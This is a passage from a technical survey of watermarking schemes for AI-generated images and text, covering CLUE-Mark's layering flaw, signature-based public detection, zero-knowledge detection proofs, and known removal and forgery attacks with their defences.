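If the vectors are Gaussian, D receives unmarked pictures, and otherwise it receives marked ones. The solver therefore has the same advantage as D. The argument works for any model, and it holds even if D requests any polynomial number of pictures under the same key, a guarantee that Gaussian Shading with a fixed nonce can't offer.

### Why the layers are so coarse

With n = 32, Shehata and colleagues use γ = 2 rather than the 2√n ≈ 11.3 that the worst-case theorem requires, because the detector recovers the noise imprecisely. If the error in each recovered number is s times the noise's own standard deviation, the average arrow has a length of about

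exp(−πγ²s²)

An unmarked picture typically gives a length of 0.04 by chance. The last column shows how many signs the same error would flip, which matters for watermarks that use only the signs.

| Recovery error s | Arrow at γ = 2 | Arrow at γ = 11.3 | Wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.02 | 3% |
| 20% | 0.60 | Below 0.001 | 6% |
| 30% | 0.32 | Below 0.001 | 9% |
| 40% | 0.13 | Below 0.001 | 12% |
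| 50% | 0.04 | Below 0.001 | 15% |

With γ = 11.3, an error of 10% is enough to stop the owner from detecting the mark. With γ = 2, the owner can still detect it at 30% but not at 50%.

Shehata and colleagues also cite a result of Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan that allows a much smaller γ if LWE resists subexponential attacks. Under that assumption, γ needs to grow only slightly faster than √(log n) · log log n. For n = 32 this expression is about 2.3 with natural logarithms, but it leaves out constants, so it can't justify a particular value of γ.

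### The covariance attack

They therefore chose γ by simulating the known attack on CLWE that exploits the unusual variance along w. The attacker collects many blocks and computes their covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues are the variances along the main directions. In unmarked noise, these should all be close to 1/(2π), or about 0.159. An eigenvalue that differs too much reveals the mark and indicates the direction of w.

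In a simulation with 10,000 samples, the attack generally succeeded for γ below 1. A larger n increased the number of samples the attack needed but not the γ at which it stopped working. An owner who marks two pictures with one key supplies 1,024 samples, which exceeds the limit of 1,000 that Shehata and colleagues set for γ = 2 and n = 32.

The limit is very conservative when the noise is layered correctly. The variance along w then falls by a fraction of about 4πγ²·exp(−πγ²), which is 0.018% at γ = 2. A deviation δ starts to become detectable after roughly n/δ² samples, which here is about a billion samples, or two million images.

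However, the sampler doesn't produce correctly layered noise. In the CLWE distribution, layer k has probability proportional to exp(−πk²/γ′²), and the paper's algebra assumes that rounding gives the same probabilities. Rounding instead gives each layer all the probability between the halfway points on either side of it. At γ = 2, the middle layer should receive 50.0% of the blocks but receives 46.9%. The layers at k = 2 and k = −2 should each receive 2.2% but receive 2.9%.

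Rounding a bell curve to whole numbers adds about 1/12 to its variance. Relative to the original variance, this excess is π/(6γ²), or 13% at γ = 2. The covariance attack can detect it far more easily than the tiny deficit in the correct distribution's variance. The table gives the approximate number of samples the attack needs for n = 32.

| γ | Variance along w, correct layers | Samples needed | Variance along w, rounding | Samples needed |
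|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50% | 130 | +32% | 310 |
| 1.5 | −2.4% | 55,000 | +23% | 610 |
| 2 | −0.018% | 1 billion | +13% | 1,900 |
| 11.3 | Practically 0 | Over 10^300 | +0.41% | 1.9 million |

At γ = 2, the excess becomes visible after four pictures, and about 20 should be enough to detect it reliably. An attacker working from finished pictures needs somewhat more, because the recovered noise contains errors. Even at the γ that the theorem requires, about 3,700 pictures are enough. The number of samples needed grows as nγ⁴, which is polynomial, so the program isn't undetectable in the formal sense either. The reduction is correct, but it applies to a different distribution.

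These figures use the units of the CLWE definition, in which the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. The paper's description of the layers suggests that the program may apply the formula directly to noise with a standard deviation of 1. That would make the layers 2.5 times finer relative to the noise. At γ = 2, the excess would then be 2.1%, and the attacker would need about 74,000 samples, or 144 pictures.

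The mistake is easy to repair. Collins and colleagues derived an exact sampler for the same distribution, which they needed for their backdoored classifier. It draws the layer number with the correct probabilities, then the position within that layer from a narrow bell curve. The remaining coordinates stay independent Gaussian numbers. The formula matched the CLWE density to within 3 × 10^−16, the precision of the computer's arithmetic. An owner could use the sampler for images by centring the layers on whole numbers instead of half-integers.

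### When the dimension is too small

An exact sampler would restore the proof, but CLWE also has to be hard at the chosen size. Shehata and colleagues offer one setting that meets the theorem's condition, n = 4 and γ = 4, and describe it as theoretically secure. But the condition on γ is only part of an asymptotic theorem, and a direction in four dimensions is easy to guess. With layers 0.25 apart in noise of standard deviation 1, as they describe, a guess within about 2.7 degrees of w or its opposite still gives half the signal, and about one random guess in 23,000 is that close. The attacker can run the owner's test on each guess and combine several pictures if one doesn't give a clear result.

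At n = 32, guessing is infeasible, but lattice reduction may work. Suppose an attacker has 96 exact blocks with γ = 2 and β = 0.01, the value of β in the published tests. The unknown layer numbers form a list of 96 small integers that almost fits a linear function of the blocks. Finding this list is a short-vector problem in 96 dimensions. By standard estimates, the vector is about eight times shorter than the shortest vector expected in a random lattice of that kind, and the LLL algorithm usually succeeds when the gap is this large.

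The attacker normally sees only the picture and has to recover the noise from it, which introduces errors that make the attack much harder. An error of 30% should stop the attack, but an error of a few per cent would not. At this size, these errors therefore protect the mark more than the lattice theorem does, though nobody has proved how much protection they give. A better method of recovering noise would help both the owner and the attacker.

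### One key per picture

An owner can stay within the limit of 1,000 samples by deriving a new direction for every picture from one master key and a counter. The detector then has to try every counter value, but it recovers the noise only once, and that step takes most of the time. Testing a million directions takes about 16 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do in seconds.

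Trying many keys also raises the chance of a false alarm. To keep the total risk at one in a million across a million keys, the owner must raise the required arrow length from 0.16 to 0.23. At γ = 2, this lowers the tolerable recovery error only from about 38% to 34%.

Shehata and colleagues suggest giving each user a separate key, so the owner can trace a picture to whoever requested it. Each user could then make only one picture before the key passed the limit. CLUE-Mark has no other way to carry a message. Identifying one key among a million conveys 20 bits, while Gaussian Shading carries 256.

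### Measured recovery and image quality

The published tests used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 1,000 prompts each from the COCO and Stable Diffusion Prompts collections. They cover two settings other than n = 32 and γ = 2. The measure is the AUC, the probability that a marked picture scores higher than an unmarked one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Shehata and colleagues also tried to remove each mark by averaging the differences between 1,000 marked pictures and their unmarked counterparts, then subtracting that average from the marked pictures.

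| Scheme | AUC before the attack (COCO / Prompts) | AUC after the attack (COCO / Prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| CLUE-Mark, n = 64, γ = 1 | 0.958 / 0.947 | 0.933 / 0.937 |
| CLUE-Mark, n = 4, γ = 4 | 0.990 / 0.997 | 0.998 / 0.989 |
| Tree-Ring | About 1 | 0.616 / 0.457 |
| Gaussian Shading, fixed nonce | About 1 | 0.458 / 0.569 |

The finer layers gave better results because that test used a more accurate method of recovering the noise. An AUC of 0.95 still means an unmarked picture outscores a marked one in 1 out of 20 comparisons, which is too often for a provider to base an accusation on.

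Surviving the averaging attack is weak evidence of undetectability. The layers lie symmetrically around zero, so the shifts cancel in the average for every γ, including values at which the covariance attack succeeds immediately. Gaussian Shading failed against the averaging attack because the test used the same nonce for every picture. The average would show no pattern if every picture had fresh signs.

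Shehata and colleagues compared image quality using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far two collections of pictures differ in the features that an image classifier extracts. CLUE-Mark's pictures were closer to the unmarked ones than Tree-Ring's or Gaussian Shading's. The comparison favours CLUE-Mark because the marked and unmarked pictures started from the same random noise and CLUE-Mark's sampler moves each block only slightly. A Gaussian Shading picture can look completely different from its unmarked counterpart and be just as good.

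### Robustness as a second priority

CLUE-Mark partly survived JPEG compression and brightness changes, but not cropping, rotation or blurring. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading kept an AUC at or near 1 under all five.

Shehata and colleagues prioritize undetectability over robustness against adversaries. They argue that no undetectable mark can be perfectly robust. An attacker can choose a new key and generate another picture from the same prompt. By undetectability, no efficient test can distinguish the two pictures by quality. A perfectly robust detector would therefore have to accept the new picture, but a sound detector must reject it.

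The argument is valid but has little relevance to ordinary editing, because its definition of quality does not depend on what a picture shows. Replacing one picture with another therefore counts as a permitted change. A mark could still survive every edit that leaves the original picture recognisable.

The schemes differ in robustness mainly because they use the recovered noise differently. An error changes a number's sign only if the number was close to zero, but it changes every block's position between layers. With three positions per check, the code-based watermark of Gunn and colleagues still works when 30% of the signs are wrong. That corresponds to a recovery error of about 1.4 times the noise's standard deviation, roughly three times what CLUE-Mark tolerates at γ = 2. Its weakness is that finding the secret checks takes few operations at practical settings.

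The later schemes CECMark and T2SMark write only to the numbers with large absolute values, whose signs rarely change. T2SMark gives each picture its own session key, but Wang and colleagues note that its session and master keys are only 16 bits long, so an attacker can try all 65,536 values. *Gaussian Shannon* (2026) encodes the message with an error-correcting code, repeats the codeword to fill the noise and scrambles it with a key. The scrambling depends only on the key and the codeword, so reusing both produces the same signs.

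Most newer work has taken the same approach. *SemBind*'s four representative schemes are Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading, the code-based watermark and a successor called Gaussian Shading++, none of which uses CLWE. *Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication* (2026) includes truncated sampling, rotations on a sphere and signs combined with learned transformations among more recent methods. The most useful result of 2026 for CLWE is the exact sampler, which its inventors built for a classifier and have not tried on images.

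## Watermarks that carry a digital signature

Most of the watermarks described so far use the same secret key for marking and detection, so only the provider can check a text. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this is unsatisfactory. A patient who wonders whether a machine wrote their medical summary may not want to send it to the company that runs the model. And a court can't reasonably ask a company accused of producing harmful text to run the test itself.

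Publishing the key would solve both problems but would let anyone watermark any text. If the key determines which words appear more often, a forger could just use those words. A digital signature avoids this because making one requires a secret key, while anyone can check it with the public key.

### What an attacker learns from a public detector

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measures how much access to an ordinary detector helps an attacker. The researchers used two-key Gumbel-max, a watermark that selects tokens with keyed random numbers. Their attackers tried to remove it from 1,000 machine-written answers and to forge it onto 1,000 human-written ones.

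| What the detector shows | Removal by changing 10% of words | Forgery by changing 10% of words | Forgery by rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no public detector) | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Yes or no | 8.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| A score for every token | 97.8% | 48.3% | 6.2% |

The detector wrongly flags about 0.1% of unmarked texts, so if it gives only a yes-or-no answer, forgeries succeed at a rate close to chance. Showing one overall score is nearly as risky as showing a score for each token, because an attacker can delete a token and see how much the overall score changes.

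Some forgers work without a detector, by collecting watermarked answers and working out which tokens the key makes more likely in a given context. This succeeded on most texts when the watermark depended on the previous two tokens, but on at most 3% when it depended on the previous three.

As a compromise, Milis and colleagues mark about half the tokens with a public key and half with a private one. A forger who raises only the public score creates a gap between the two scores, which the provider can test for. But a careful forger can stop before the gap is large enough to notice. When forgers could see the token scores and changed 20% of the words, up to 45% of such forgeries passed both of the provider's tests.

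*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) relies instead on how hard it is to work out the marking method from a published detector. According to Fairoze and colleagues, that approach trains one model to mark text and another to detect the watermark, and has no formal guarantee.

### Signing the opening of a text

Photographs can carry a signature in their metadata, but plain text has none, so Fairoze and colleagues hide the signature in the choice of words. In its most compact setting, their method works as follows.

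1. The model writes 16 characters in the usual way.
2. The provider hashes these characters and signs the hash. It then masks the signature with a second hash of the same characters, so that the signature's bits look random.
3. The model drafts the next 16 characters. A third hash turns this draft, together with the blocks accepted since the opening, into two bits.
4. If these match the next two bits of the masked signature, the provider keeps the draft. Otherwise the model drafts the block again, which takes four attempts on average.
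5. This continues until the text contains the whole signature.

Anyone with the public key can recompute the hashes, remove the mask and check the signature against the opening. This took about 0.01 seconds when the signature's starting position was known. The detector for the 2023 secret-key watermark of Christ, Gunn and Zamir took between 10 and 10,000 seconds.

Redrafting can fail when the next word is predictable. After "Tyrannosaurus", for example, the next word is almost certainly "Rex", whichever bits are needed. An error-correcting code lets the provider accept up to two wrong blocks, but lengthens the signature from 328 to 360 bits.

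The proof of undetectability requires each block to have high entropy. Alrabiah and colleagues estimate that typical text has one bit of entropy per word, and at that rate 16 characters contain fewer than three bits. The same openings therefore recur often, and each produces the same masked signature every time. Someone who repeats a prompt many times could notice that about three quarters of the usual continuations never appear after a given opening.

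Fairoze and colleagues tested quality by asking GPT-4 Turbo to score 250 completions per setting. Every method, including unmarked generation, averaged between 27 and 40 out of 100, with a wide spread. The test would have revealed a large loss of quality, but probably not a small one.

### How much text a signature needs

A 328-bit signature needs 164 blocks at two bits per block. With the opening block, the text is 165 blocks of 16 characters, or 2,640 characters, which is about 660 tokens at four characters per token. Either embedding one bit per block or using 32-character blocks doubles the length.

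Fairoze and colleagues report about 1,000 tokens for each of the 16-character settings and 2,000 for the 32-character one. These figures don't quite fit the sums above, but they are proportional to the total number of characters drafted, including rejected ones.

The table repeats the calculation for other signatures, without error correction. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes of the RSA, ECDSA and 384-bit BLS signatures, all for 128-bit security.

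| Signature | Bits | Characters of text | Tokens, roughly | Designed to resist quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS, as implemented | 328 | 2,640 | 660 | No |
| BLS on a common curve | 384 | 3,088 | 770 | No |
| ECDSA | 512 | 4,112 | 1,030 | No |
| RSA | 3,072 | 24,592 | 6,100 | No |
| FN-DSA-512 | 5,328 | 42,640 | 10,700 | Yes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 19,360 | 154,896 | 38,700 | Yes |

The lattice signature ML-DSA-44 is 2,420 bytes long, so it requires about 26,000 words of text, 59 times as much as the implemented scheme. Embedding eight bits per block would reduce the text to about 39,000 characters, but each block would then take 256 drafts on average and need far more entropy than a 16-character block of ordinary text contains.

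Switching to post-quantum signatures is less urgent than switching to post-quantum encryption, because nobody can forge signatures with a quantum computer until one exists. A provider could use short signatures for now and withdraw the key later, but the signatures in old texts would then prove little unless somebody had timestamped those texts. The undisclosed weaknesses in current public-key algorithms make it harder to say how long short signatures will remain safe.

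### One typo breaks the signature, but a forger needs only 16 characters

Changing one character in the opening changes both the mask and the hash that the provider signed. Changing a character in a later block scrambles the bits of every block after it, because each hash includes the accepted blocks before it. The error-correcting code can repair only a couple of errors, so it helps only if the change comes near the end. Inserting or deleting a character moves every later block boundary.

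The mark therefore survives only if some stretch of about 440 words remains intact. If an editor changes one word in 100 at random, a given stretch survives about 1% of the time. A long answer can carry several signatures, and only one needs to survive. With ML-DSA-44, a single typo could invalidate a signature spread over 26,000 words.

Protection against forgery is also limited. The signature covers only the opening of an answer, which has 16 characters in these settings. The theorem guarantees only that a forged text shares a passage of that length with some genuine answer.

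A forger can request one answer, extract its signature and keep the opening, such as "The best way to ". They can then write a new continuation with their own model, redrafting each block until it encodes the same bits as the original. Every hash they need is public, and the work takes about 656 short drafts. Fairoze and colleagues include the earlier blocks in each hash to make such replacement harder. This stops a forger from swapping blocks independently, but not from rewriting the text from left to right.

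The provider can prevent this forgery by signing a longer opening, but the text that carries the signature still needs a separate signature.

### Signatures that tolerate small changes

Lin and colleagues solve this by dividing an answer into long blocks, each carrying the signature of the one before it. To tolerate edits, they replace the ordinary signature with a robust one, which remains valid for any text close to the signed text but not for text far from everything the provider signed.

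The main tool is a property-preserving hash. It is much shorter than the text, but comparing the hashes of two texts shows whether the texts are close. This must hold even if an attacker knows the hash function and chooses both texts. A robust signature consists of this hash and an ordinary signature on it. The verifier first checks the ordinary signature, then compares the signed hash with the hash of the text in question.

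An error-correcting code shows how a short hash can reveal a small difference. Suppose the positions of a seven-bit string are numbered from 1 to 7, and the hash is the sum of the positions that contain a 1, added in binary without carrying. For 1100100, these positions are 1, 2 and 5, and the hash is 6. If someone changes the fourth bit, the string becomes 1101100 and the hash becomes 2. Adding 6 and 2 in the same way gives 4, the position of the change.

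Codes for longer strings can locate many changes. In Lin and colleagues' version, the signature also contains an ordinary hash of the original, which the verifier uses to check that the reconstruction is correct.

This reconstruction makes the watermark recoverable. Robust recovery means that if someone copies a long enough passage with only small changes, the verifier obtains the original wording, except for the last block. Unforgeable recovery means that everything the verifier recovers comes from an answer the provider gave. The verifier needs neither the model nor the prompt, so a teacher could see what a student had copied and then altered. With public verification, however, anyone who has the edited text can also recover the original wording, including a name the user had replaced for privacy.

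Robust signatures require only an ordinary signature scheme and a collision-resistant hash function, for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. The assumptions for the complete watermark also depend on how the provider embeds the signatures.

| | Secret detection key | Public detection key |
|---|---|---|
| Method of embedding | Ideal pseudorandom code | Redrafting, as in Fairoze and colleagues |
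| Further assumption | LPN is hard for subexponential attackers | Hash functions behave like random functions |
| Changed bits tolerated per block | A constant fraction | A fraction that shrinks as the security parameter grows |

Both versions are designed to tolerate only substitutions. The verifier tries every starting point, so cropping a passage or adding text around it doesn't prevent verification, but an insertion or deletion inside a block can make that block unusable. The public version also requires the opening of each block to stay unchanged. Lin and colleagues expect that similar signatures can be built to tolerate insertions and deletions.

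Verification is guaranteed to succeed if two consecutive blocks are close to the original, but success proves only that the first block is close. In a longer chain, success proves this for every block except the last.

The secret-key version needs unusually random text. The entropy condition in its theorem can't be met as written, because it requires more than two bits of entropy per bit of text, and a bit can hold at most one. A direct calculation gives a lower requirement of at least about half a bit of entropy per bit, which the sampling rule needs to keep errors below the quarter of bits at which the code fails. Ordinary text has closer to one bit of entropy per 17 bits. The protection against forgery doesn't depend on entropy, so predictable text makes the provider miss its own answers rather than accept forged ones.

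In the public version, the signature takes up space that could otherwise be used to tolerate more changes to the text. Suppose each block must hold a 384-bit signature, a 256-bit hash and enough information to locate changes in one bit out of 2,000. At two embedded bits per 16 characters, the block needs at least 8,500 characters, even with an ideal code and no space used to correct errors in the embedded bits. A block of that size tolerates about a dozen changed letters, and the verifier needs two such blocks, or roughly 2,800 words.

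### Proving detection without revealing the key

A provider can also keep an ordinary secret-key watermark and prove the result of each test. It first publishes a commitment to its detection key, as an owner does with a secret fingerprint. When someone submits a text, the provider runs the detector and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the text scores above the threshold under the committed key. Anyone can check the proof, but it reveals nothing else about the key.

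The number of equations depends mainly on the keyed function, which the detector evaluates for every token. One application of SHA-256 takes around 27,000 equations, so a 360-token answer needs about 10 million. Hash functions designed for such proofs take a few hundred equations each, which reduces the total to around 100,000.

Checking takes far less work. In the proof system ZKROWNN uses, a proof of detection would be about as short as a proof of model ownership.

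If the detector has to search for the point where the mark begins, the provider can run that search outside the proof and prove only the successful test. Proving that a text is unmarked takes more work, because the proof must cover every possible starting point.

Unlike an embedded signature, the proof doesn't have to fit into the text. The provider could therefore use a proof system based on hash functions. Such systems should resist quantum computers, but their proofs often take up 100 kilobytes or more.

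The drawback is that the provider has to take part in every test. It sees the text and can refuse to answer, so the scheme doesn't help the patient with the medical summary. It is more useful to the court, because the provider can't lie about the result. Publishing proofs for any text on request also gives attackers a yes-or-no detector, though this barely helped forgers in the experiments by Milis and colleagues.

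### When a small change alters the meaning

"The drug is now approved" and "The drug is not approved" differ by one letter, or two bits in the usual encoding. A robust signature on the first sentence is also valid for the second, and any watermark that survives small edits would also remain valid after this change.

Milis and colleagues call this a piggyback attack, and it requires no knowledge of the key. When they replaced 10% of the words in marked answers without using a detector, the two-key watermark was still detectable in 93% of the answers. An attacker could make the same number of changes to names, figures and negations, and the detector would attribute the altered text to the provider.

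Zhao and colleagues' exact second test avoids the problem but can't attribute a text that has been edited even lightly. Recoverability is a better compromise where it works, because a judge can compare the altered sentence with the original.

For images, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tried to measure similarity by content instead. A neural network summarises each picture as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which should barely change when someone crops or compresses the picture. The provider signs the embedding and hides it in the picture along with the signature. The verifier checks the signature, then compares the signed embedding with the embedding of the picture being checked.

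The scheme is unforgeable only if nobody can find two different-looking pictures with similar embeddings, and current networks fall far short of this. One of the best, SSCD, ranked a pair of related pictures above an unrelated pair 98.6% of the time. After an attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 255, the figure fell to 5.7%. A forger could alter a harmful picture until its embedding matched that of a genuine one, then copy the genuine picture's signed data into the harmful one.

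Hiding the data is also difficult at present, because the watermark considered for this purpose holds at most about 200 bits, too few for even a BLS signature alone. The provider could instead hide a short reference to a database, but then nobody could check a picture while the database was offline.

Lin and colleagues suggest replacing the embedding with a property-preserving hash, which provably resists deliberately chosen collisions. But such a hash would compare pixel values rather than content. The known constructions for pixel distances rely on a recently proposed assumption and may be too inefficient for 256 brightness levels.

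## Removing a watermark without solving the hard problem

A hardness assumption protects a watermark's key, but an attacker can erase the mark without the key by finding an unmarked answer that is just as good. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under two conditions, an attacker can turn a marked answer into an unmarked one of equal quality, whichever scheme the provider uses. They conclude that unremovable watermarks, which they call strong, are impossible wherever those conditions hold. Weak watermarks, which only have to withstand specified changes, are still possible.

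### A random walk away from the mark

The attacker must be able to score how well an answer fits the prompt. They must also be able to make small random changes to the answer that have a reasonable chance of keeping the score up, for example by blanking out a few words and having a small language model fill them in.

1. The attacker scores the marked answer.
2. They make a small random change and score the result.
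3. If the new score is at least as high as the original one, they keep the change. Otherwise they discard it.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the text no longer depends on where the walk began.

Neither the changes nor the scores depend on the key. Once the final text no longer depends on the starting text, it is as unrelated to the key as a text fixed in advance, so a sound detector must not flag it.

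Suppose a text has 100 places where either of two words would work equally well, and the key determines the choice at each. The marked text agrees with the key at all 100 places, which is 10 standard deviations above the 50 expected by chance. At each step of the walk, the attacker picks one place at random and chooses its word again at random. Agreement with the key falls to an average of 3.7 standard deviations above chance after 100 steps, and 1.3 after 200. If half of all attempted changes lower the quality and are rejected, the attacker needs about 400 attempts to complete 200 steps.

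In this example the meaning stays the same, but the proof doesn't require that. A student who needs an essay can accept a different one that would get the same grade.

If the detector's false-positive rate is f, the basic theorem guarantees success with probability about (1 − f)/2, or 45% for f = 10%. The factor of one half appears because Zhang and colleagues assume only that the walk works from answers of at least median quality. If it also works from worse answers, the probability rises to almost 1 − f. The attacker needs about t/p attempts, where t is the number of steps after which the result barely depends on the starting answer, and p is the chance that a change preserves quality. The theorem doesn't show that t is small, so only experiments can show whether the attack is practical.

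### Long texts, code and images

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 200-token news articles written by Llama 2 7B and watermarked with three different schemes. The attack cut the average detection scores from 3.5–8.2 standard deviations to 0.7–1.6, and GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original articles. The small model that filled the gaps could not have written articles of this quality itself, since GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version in all 40 comparisons. Longer texts normally make a watermark easier to detect, but after the attack the score stopped rising with length.

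Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, reached a less favourable result for the attacker. They ran walks of up to 1,000 steps on answers to prompts such as a request for a 500-word news article. When language models were then given the final text and two possible starting texts, they identified the right one in all 4,555 tests, so the walks had not erased all traces of the starting text. The best automatic judge of quality had an accuracy score (F1) of only 77%. On average, the walks removed the watermark from 26% of texts, but the estimate fell to about 10% after human reviewers rejected damaged texts.

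The test of origins is stricter than an attacker needs to meet. An article can lose its watermark but keep its topic and structure, and so remain easy to trace. The removal rates are more relevant, and they vary widely. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one of the three watermarks from 75% of texts, or 49% after review, while changing single words never removed another of the three. Ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts per combination.

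These rates also depend heavily on the judge. If 1% of the changes it accepts damage the text, the text has only a 22% chance of being undamaged after 150 accepted changes. At 0.1%, the chance is 86%. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better automatic judges could make the attack viable.

They also doubt that small edits can always lead from one good answer to another through good answers alone. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* this way would produce many incoherent stories, so a walk that accepts only good stories might never reach the second from the first. But an attacker doesn't need to reach a different story if there are unmarked versions of *Star Wars* nearby. The objection therefore helps only a watermark in the choice of plot, and the schemes in these experiments mark the choice of words.

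Watermarks should be easier to remove from computer programs than from essays. An attacker can check a program's quality fairly reliably with tests, and can rename variables without changing what the program does. The task determines much of a program's text, so a watermark depends on free choices such as names, comments and the order of independent steps, and an automatic tool can redo these in one pass. If a prompt has only one good answer, the attacker can't alter it without making it worse, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the provider has no way to watermark it either.

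For images, they repainted small random squares with a slightly weaker image model. They tested two common watermarks, measuring the chance that an unwatermarked image would match the watermark at least as well. After 100 accepted changes, that chance had risen from about one in 50,000 or less to one in 17 for one watermark and one in five for the other. They call these results preliminary because the two image models were so similar in strength.

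### How many symbols an attacker has to change

The random-walk theorem doesn't say how much of an answer has to change. Pseudorandom codes made of bits can't survive changes to half of them. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, extended this limit to larger alphabets, for errors that hit each symbol independently. If an attacker replaces every symbol with a random one from an alphabet of q symbols, each stays the same by chance with probability 1/q. The attacker therefore changes an average share of

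1 − 1/q

and the result is a completely random string, which a sound detector must not flag. This holds without any hardness assumption.

| Alphabet | q | Share of symbols at the limit | Symbols left unchanged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 2 | 50% | 500 |
| Four letters | 4 | 75% | 250 |
| Bytes | 256 | 99.6% | 4 |
| GPT-4's tokens | 100,277 | 99.999% | 0.01 |

Gunn and colleagues' image watermark uses 16,384 signs to carry the mark. Replacing them all with coin flips removes the watermark and changes about 8,192 of them, give or take 64. An owner can tolerate nearly that many changes with a simple scheme that uses one secret random string as the codeword and accepts any string that differs from it in less than 48% of positions. A random string passes about once in six million tries. This scheme isn't undetectable, because it repeats its codeword, but Christ and Gunn's undetectable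 code can also tolerate changes to nearly half the signs. Allowing more false positives doesn't raise this limit, because the coin flips leave a random string. A detector that wrongly flags half of all random strings still misses half of the attacked ones.

The limit matters little in practice for whole tokens, because an attacker would have to replace nearly every token to reach it. Text watermarks usually fail much earlier, since each token carries little of the signal.

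Francati and colleagues then looked for an ordinary edit that would defeat the image watermark. Noise, blur and colour changes left at most 26% of the signs wrong, and heavy JPEG compression left 32% wrong, but the watermark survived them all. When they cropped a thin border off the picture and enlarged the rest to the original size, close to 50% of the signs were wrong. The decoder failed in every one of more than 1,000 cases, although the pictures looked almost the same.

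Cropping and resizing a picture probably moves the watermark instead of destroying it. When Francati and colleagues filled the cropped border with black, so that the rest of the picture stayed in place, only 16.7% of the signs were wrong. Shrinking a picture and enlarging it again left 12.1% wrong. An owner could therefore try to undo the edit by testing a range of crops and sizes, though this would need more computation and a slightly stricter threshold. The theorem covers random errors, whereas cropping is a much more orderly change.

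### Small changes in the right directions

An attacker who knows how a detector works can do much better than introducing random errors. Gunn and colleagues' detector uses only the signs of the starting noise, and many of those numbers are so close to zero that a tiny change flips their sign. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025) based a removal attack on this in *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking*. Undetectability doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker already knows that the picture is marked and doesn't have to find the codeword.

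The starting noise, treated as a list of 16,384 numbers, has a length of about 128. Flipping the easiest 5% of signs takes a change of length 2, whereas random noise has to be about 20 long to flip as many. (Lee and colleagues put the advantage at up to 15 times, but their own table fits a factor of about 10.)

In tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the attacker had only the picture and had to estimate its starting noise. A change of length 8 removed the watermark from 31% of pictures, compared with 3% for random noise. An attacker who knew the exact starting noise succeeded in only 12% of cases. Attacking an estimate works better because the detector also relies on a similar estimate.

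The defence is a secret rotation. Suppose two of the numbers are (0.1, 1.2). An attacker who sees them knows that lowering the first by slightly more than 0.1 flips its sign. If the owner first rotates this point by a secret angle, the attacker sees a different point at the same distance from zero and can't tell which direction leads to the nearest sign change. Rotated Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, so the pictures don't get worse.

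Lee and colleagues proved that an efficient attacker who sees only marked pictures can then do no better than random noise of the same length. The proof requires a detector that accepts everything close enough to a codeword. The rotation adds 1.1 seconds per picture, and its matrix takes up 1.07 GB. For Stable Diffusion XL, which starts from 65,536 numbers, the matrix would need about 17 GB.

### When the attacker can query the detector

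This guarantee assumes that nobody outside the company can use the detector, but that assumption is becoming less realistic. Google already lets the public test for its SynthID watermark, and Anthropic has announced a detection service for its text watermarks (Lee and Chang, 2026, *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*).

An attacker can recover the secret rotation from yes-or-no answers alone. The attacker adds many random noise patterns to marked starting points and submits the results all at once. The patterns that hide the mark reach slightly further along the hidden axes than the others, and a standard statistical method can find the axes from this difference. For 16,384 numbers, the attack took about 268 million queries and 23 hours on five GPUs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the recovered axes scored between 0.87 and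 0.99 on average, compared with 0.008 for guessing. The rotation is the same for every picture, so the attacker has to recover it only once.

In this experiment, the attacker submitted starting noise directly. A public service accepts pictures instead, so the attacker would have to generate them. At 2.5 seconds per picture, one graphics card would need about 21 years to generate 268 million, but the work is easy to divide among many cards and accounts.

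Lee and Chang's new scheme prevents the attack by giving each picture a rotation of its own.

1. The program draws a random number r, encodes it with a pseudorandom code, and stores the codeword in the signs of the first half of the starting noise.
2. It computes a pseudorandom string from r and stores it in the signs of the second half.
3. It rotates the second half by a matrix derived from r.
4. It rotates the whole list by a long-term secret matrix.

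The detector reverses the long-term rotation, reads r from the first half and uses it to check the second. It tolerates more errors in the first half than in the second, by at least 3.7 percentage points for 16,384 numbers. Noise strong enough to exceed the first half's limit therefore almost certainly exceeds the second's too. This means the detector's answers depend on the second half, and because the program never uses that half's rotation again, they reveal practically nothing about the long-term matrix.

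In the security game, the attacker collects marked pictures, submits one batch of queries and sees all the answers. They receive the picture whose mark they have to remove only after that. The theorem states that no efficient attacker does noticeably better than random noise √2 times as long as their own change. The factor of √2 allows for an attacker who can tell the two halves apart and puts the whole change into one of them.

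The proof assumes that the pseudorandom code, the pseudorandom function and the rotation generator are secure. The code here is only 8,192 bits long, even shorter than the image codes that other researchers have attacked, but the secret rotation keeps outsiders from reading its codewords directly.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, marking takes 0.1 seconds and detection an extra 0.2. On the XL version, these times rise to 1.2 and 1.9 seconds, compared with 7.3 seconds to generate a picture. The scheme needs about 25% more memory than the earlier defence. Image quality stayed about the same. The scheme still detected the watermark in 93% of pictures after fairly strong JPEG compression.

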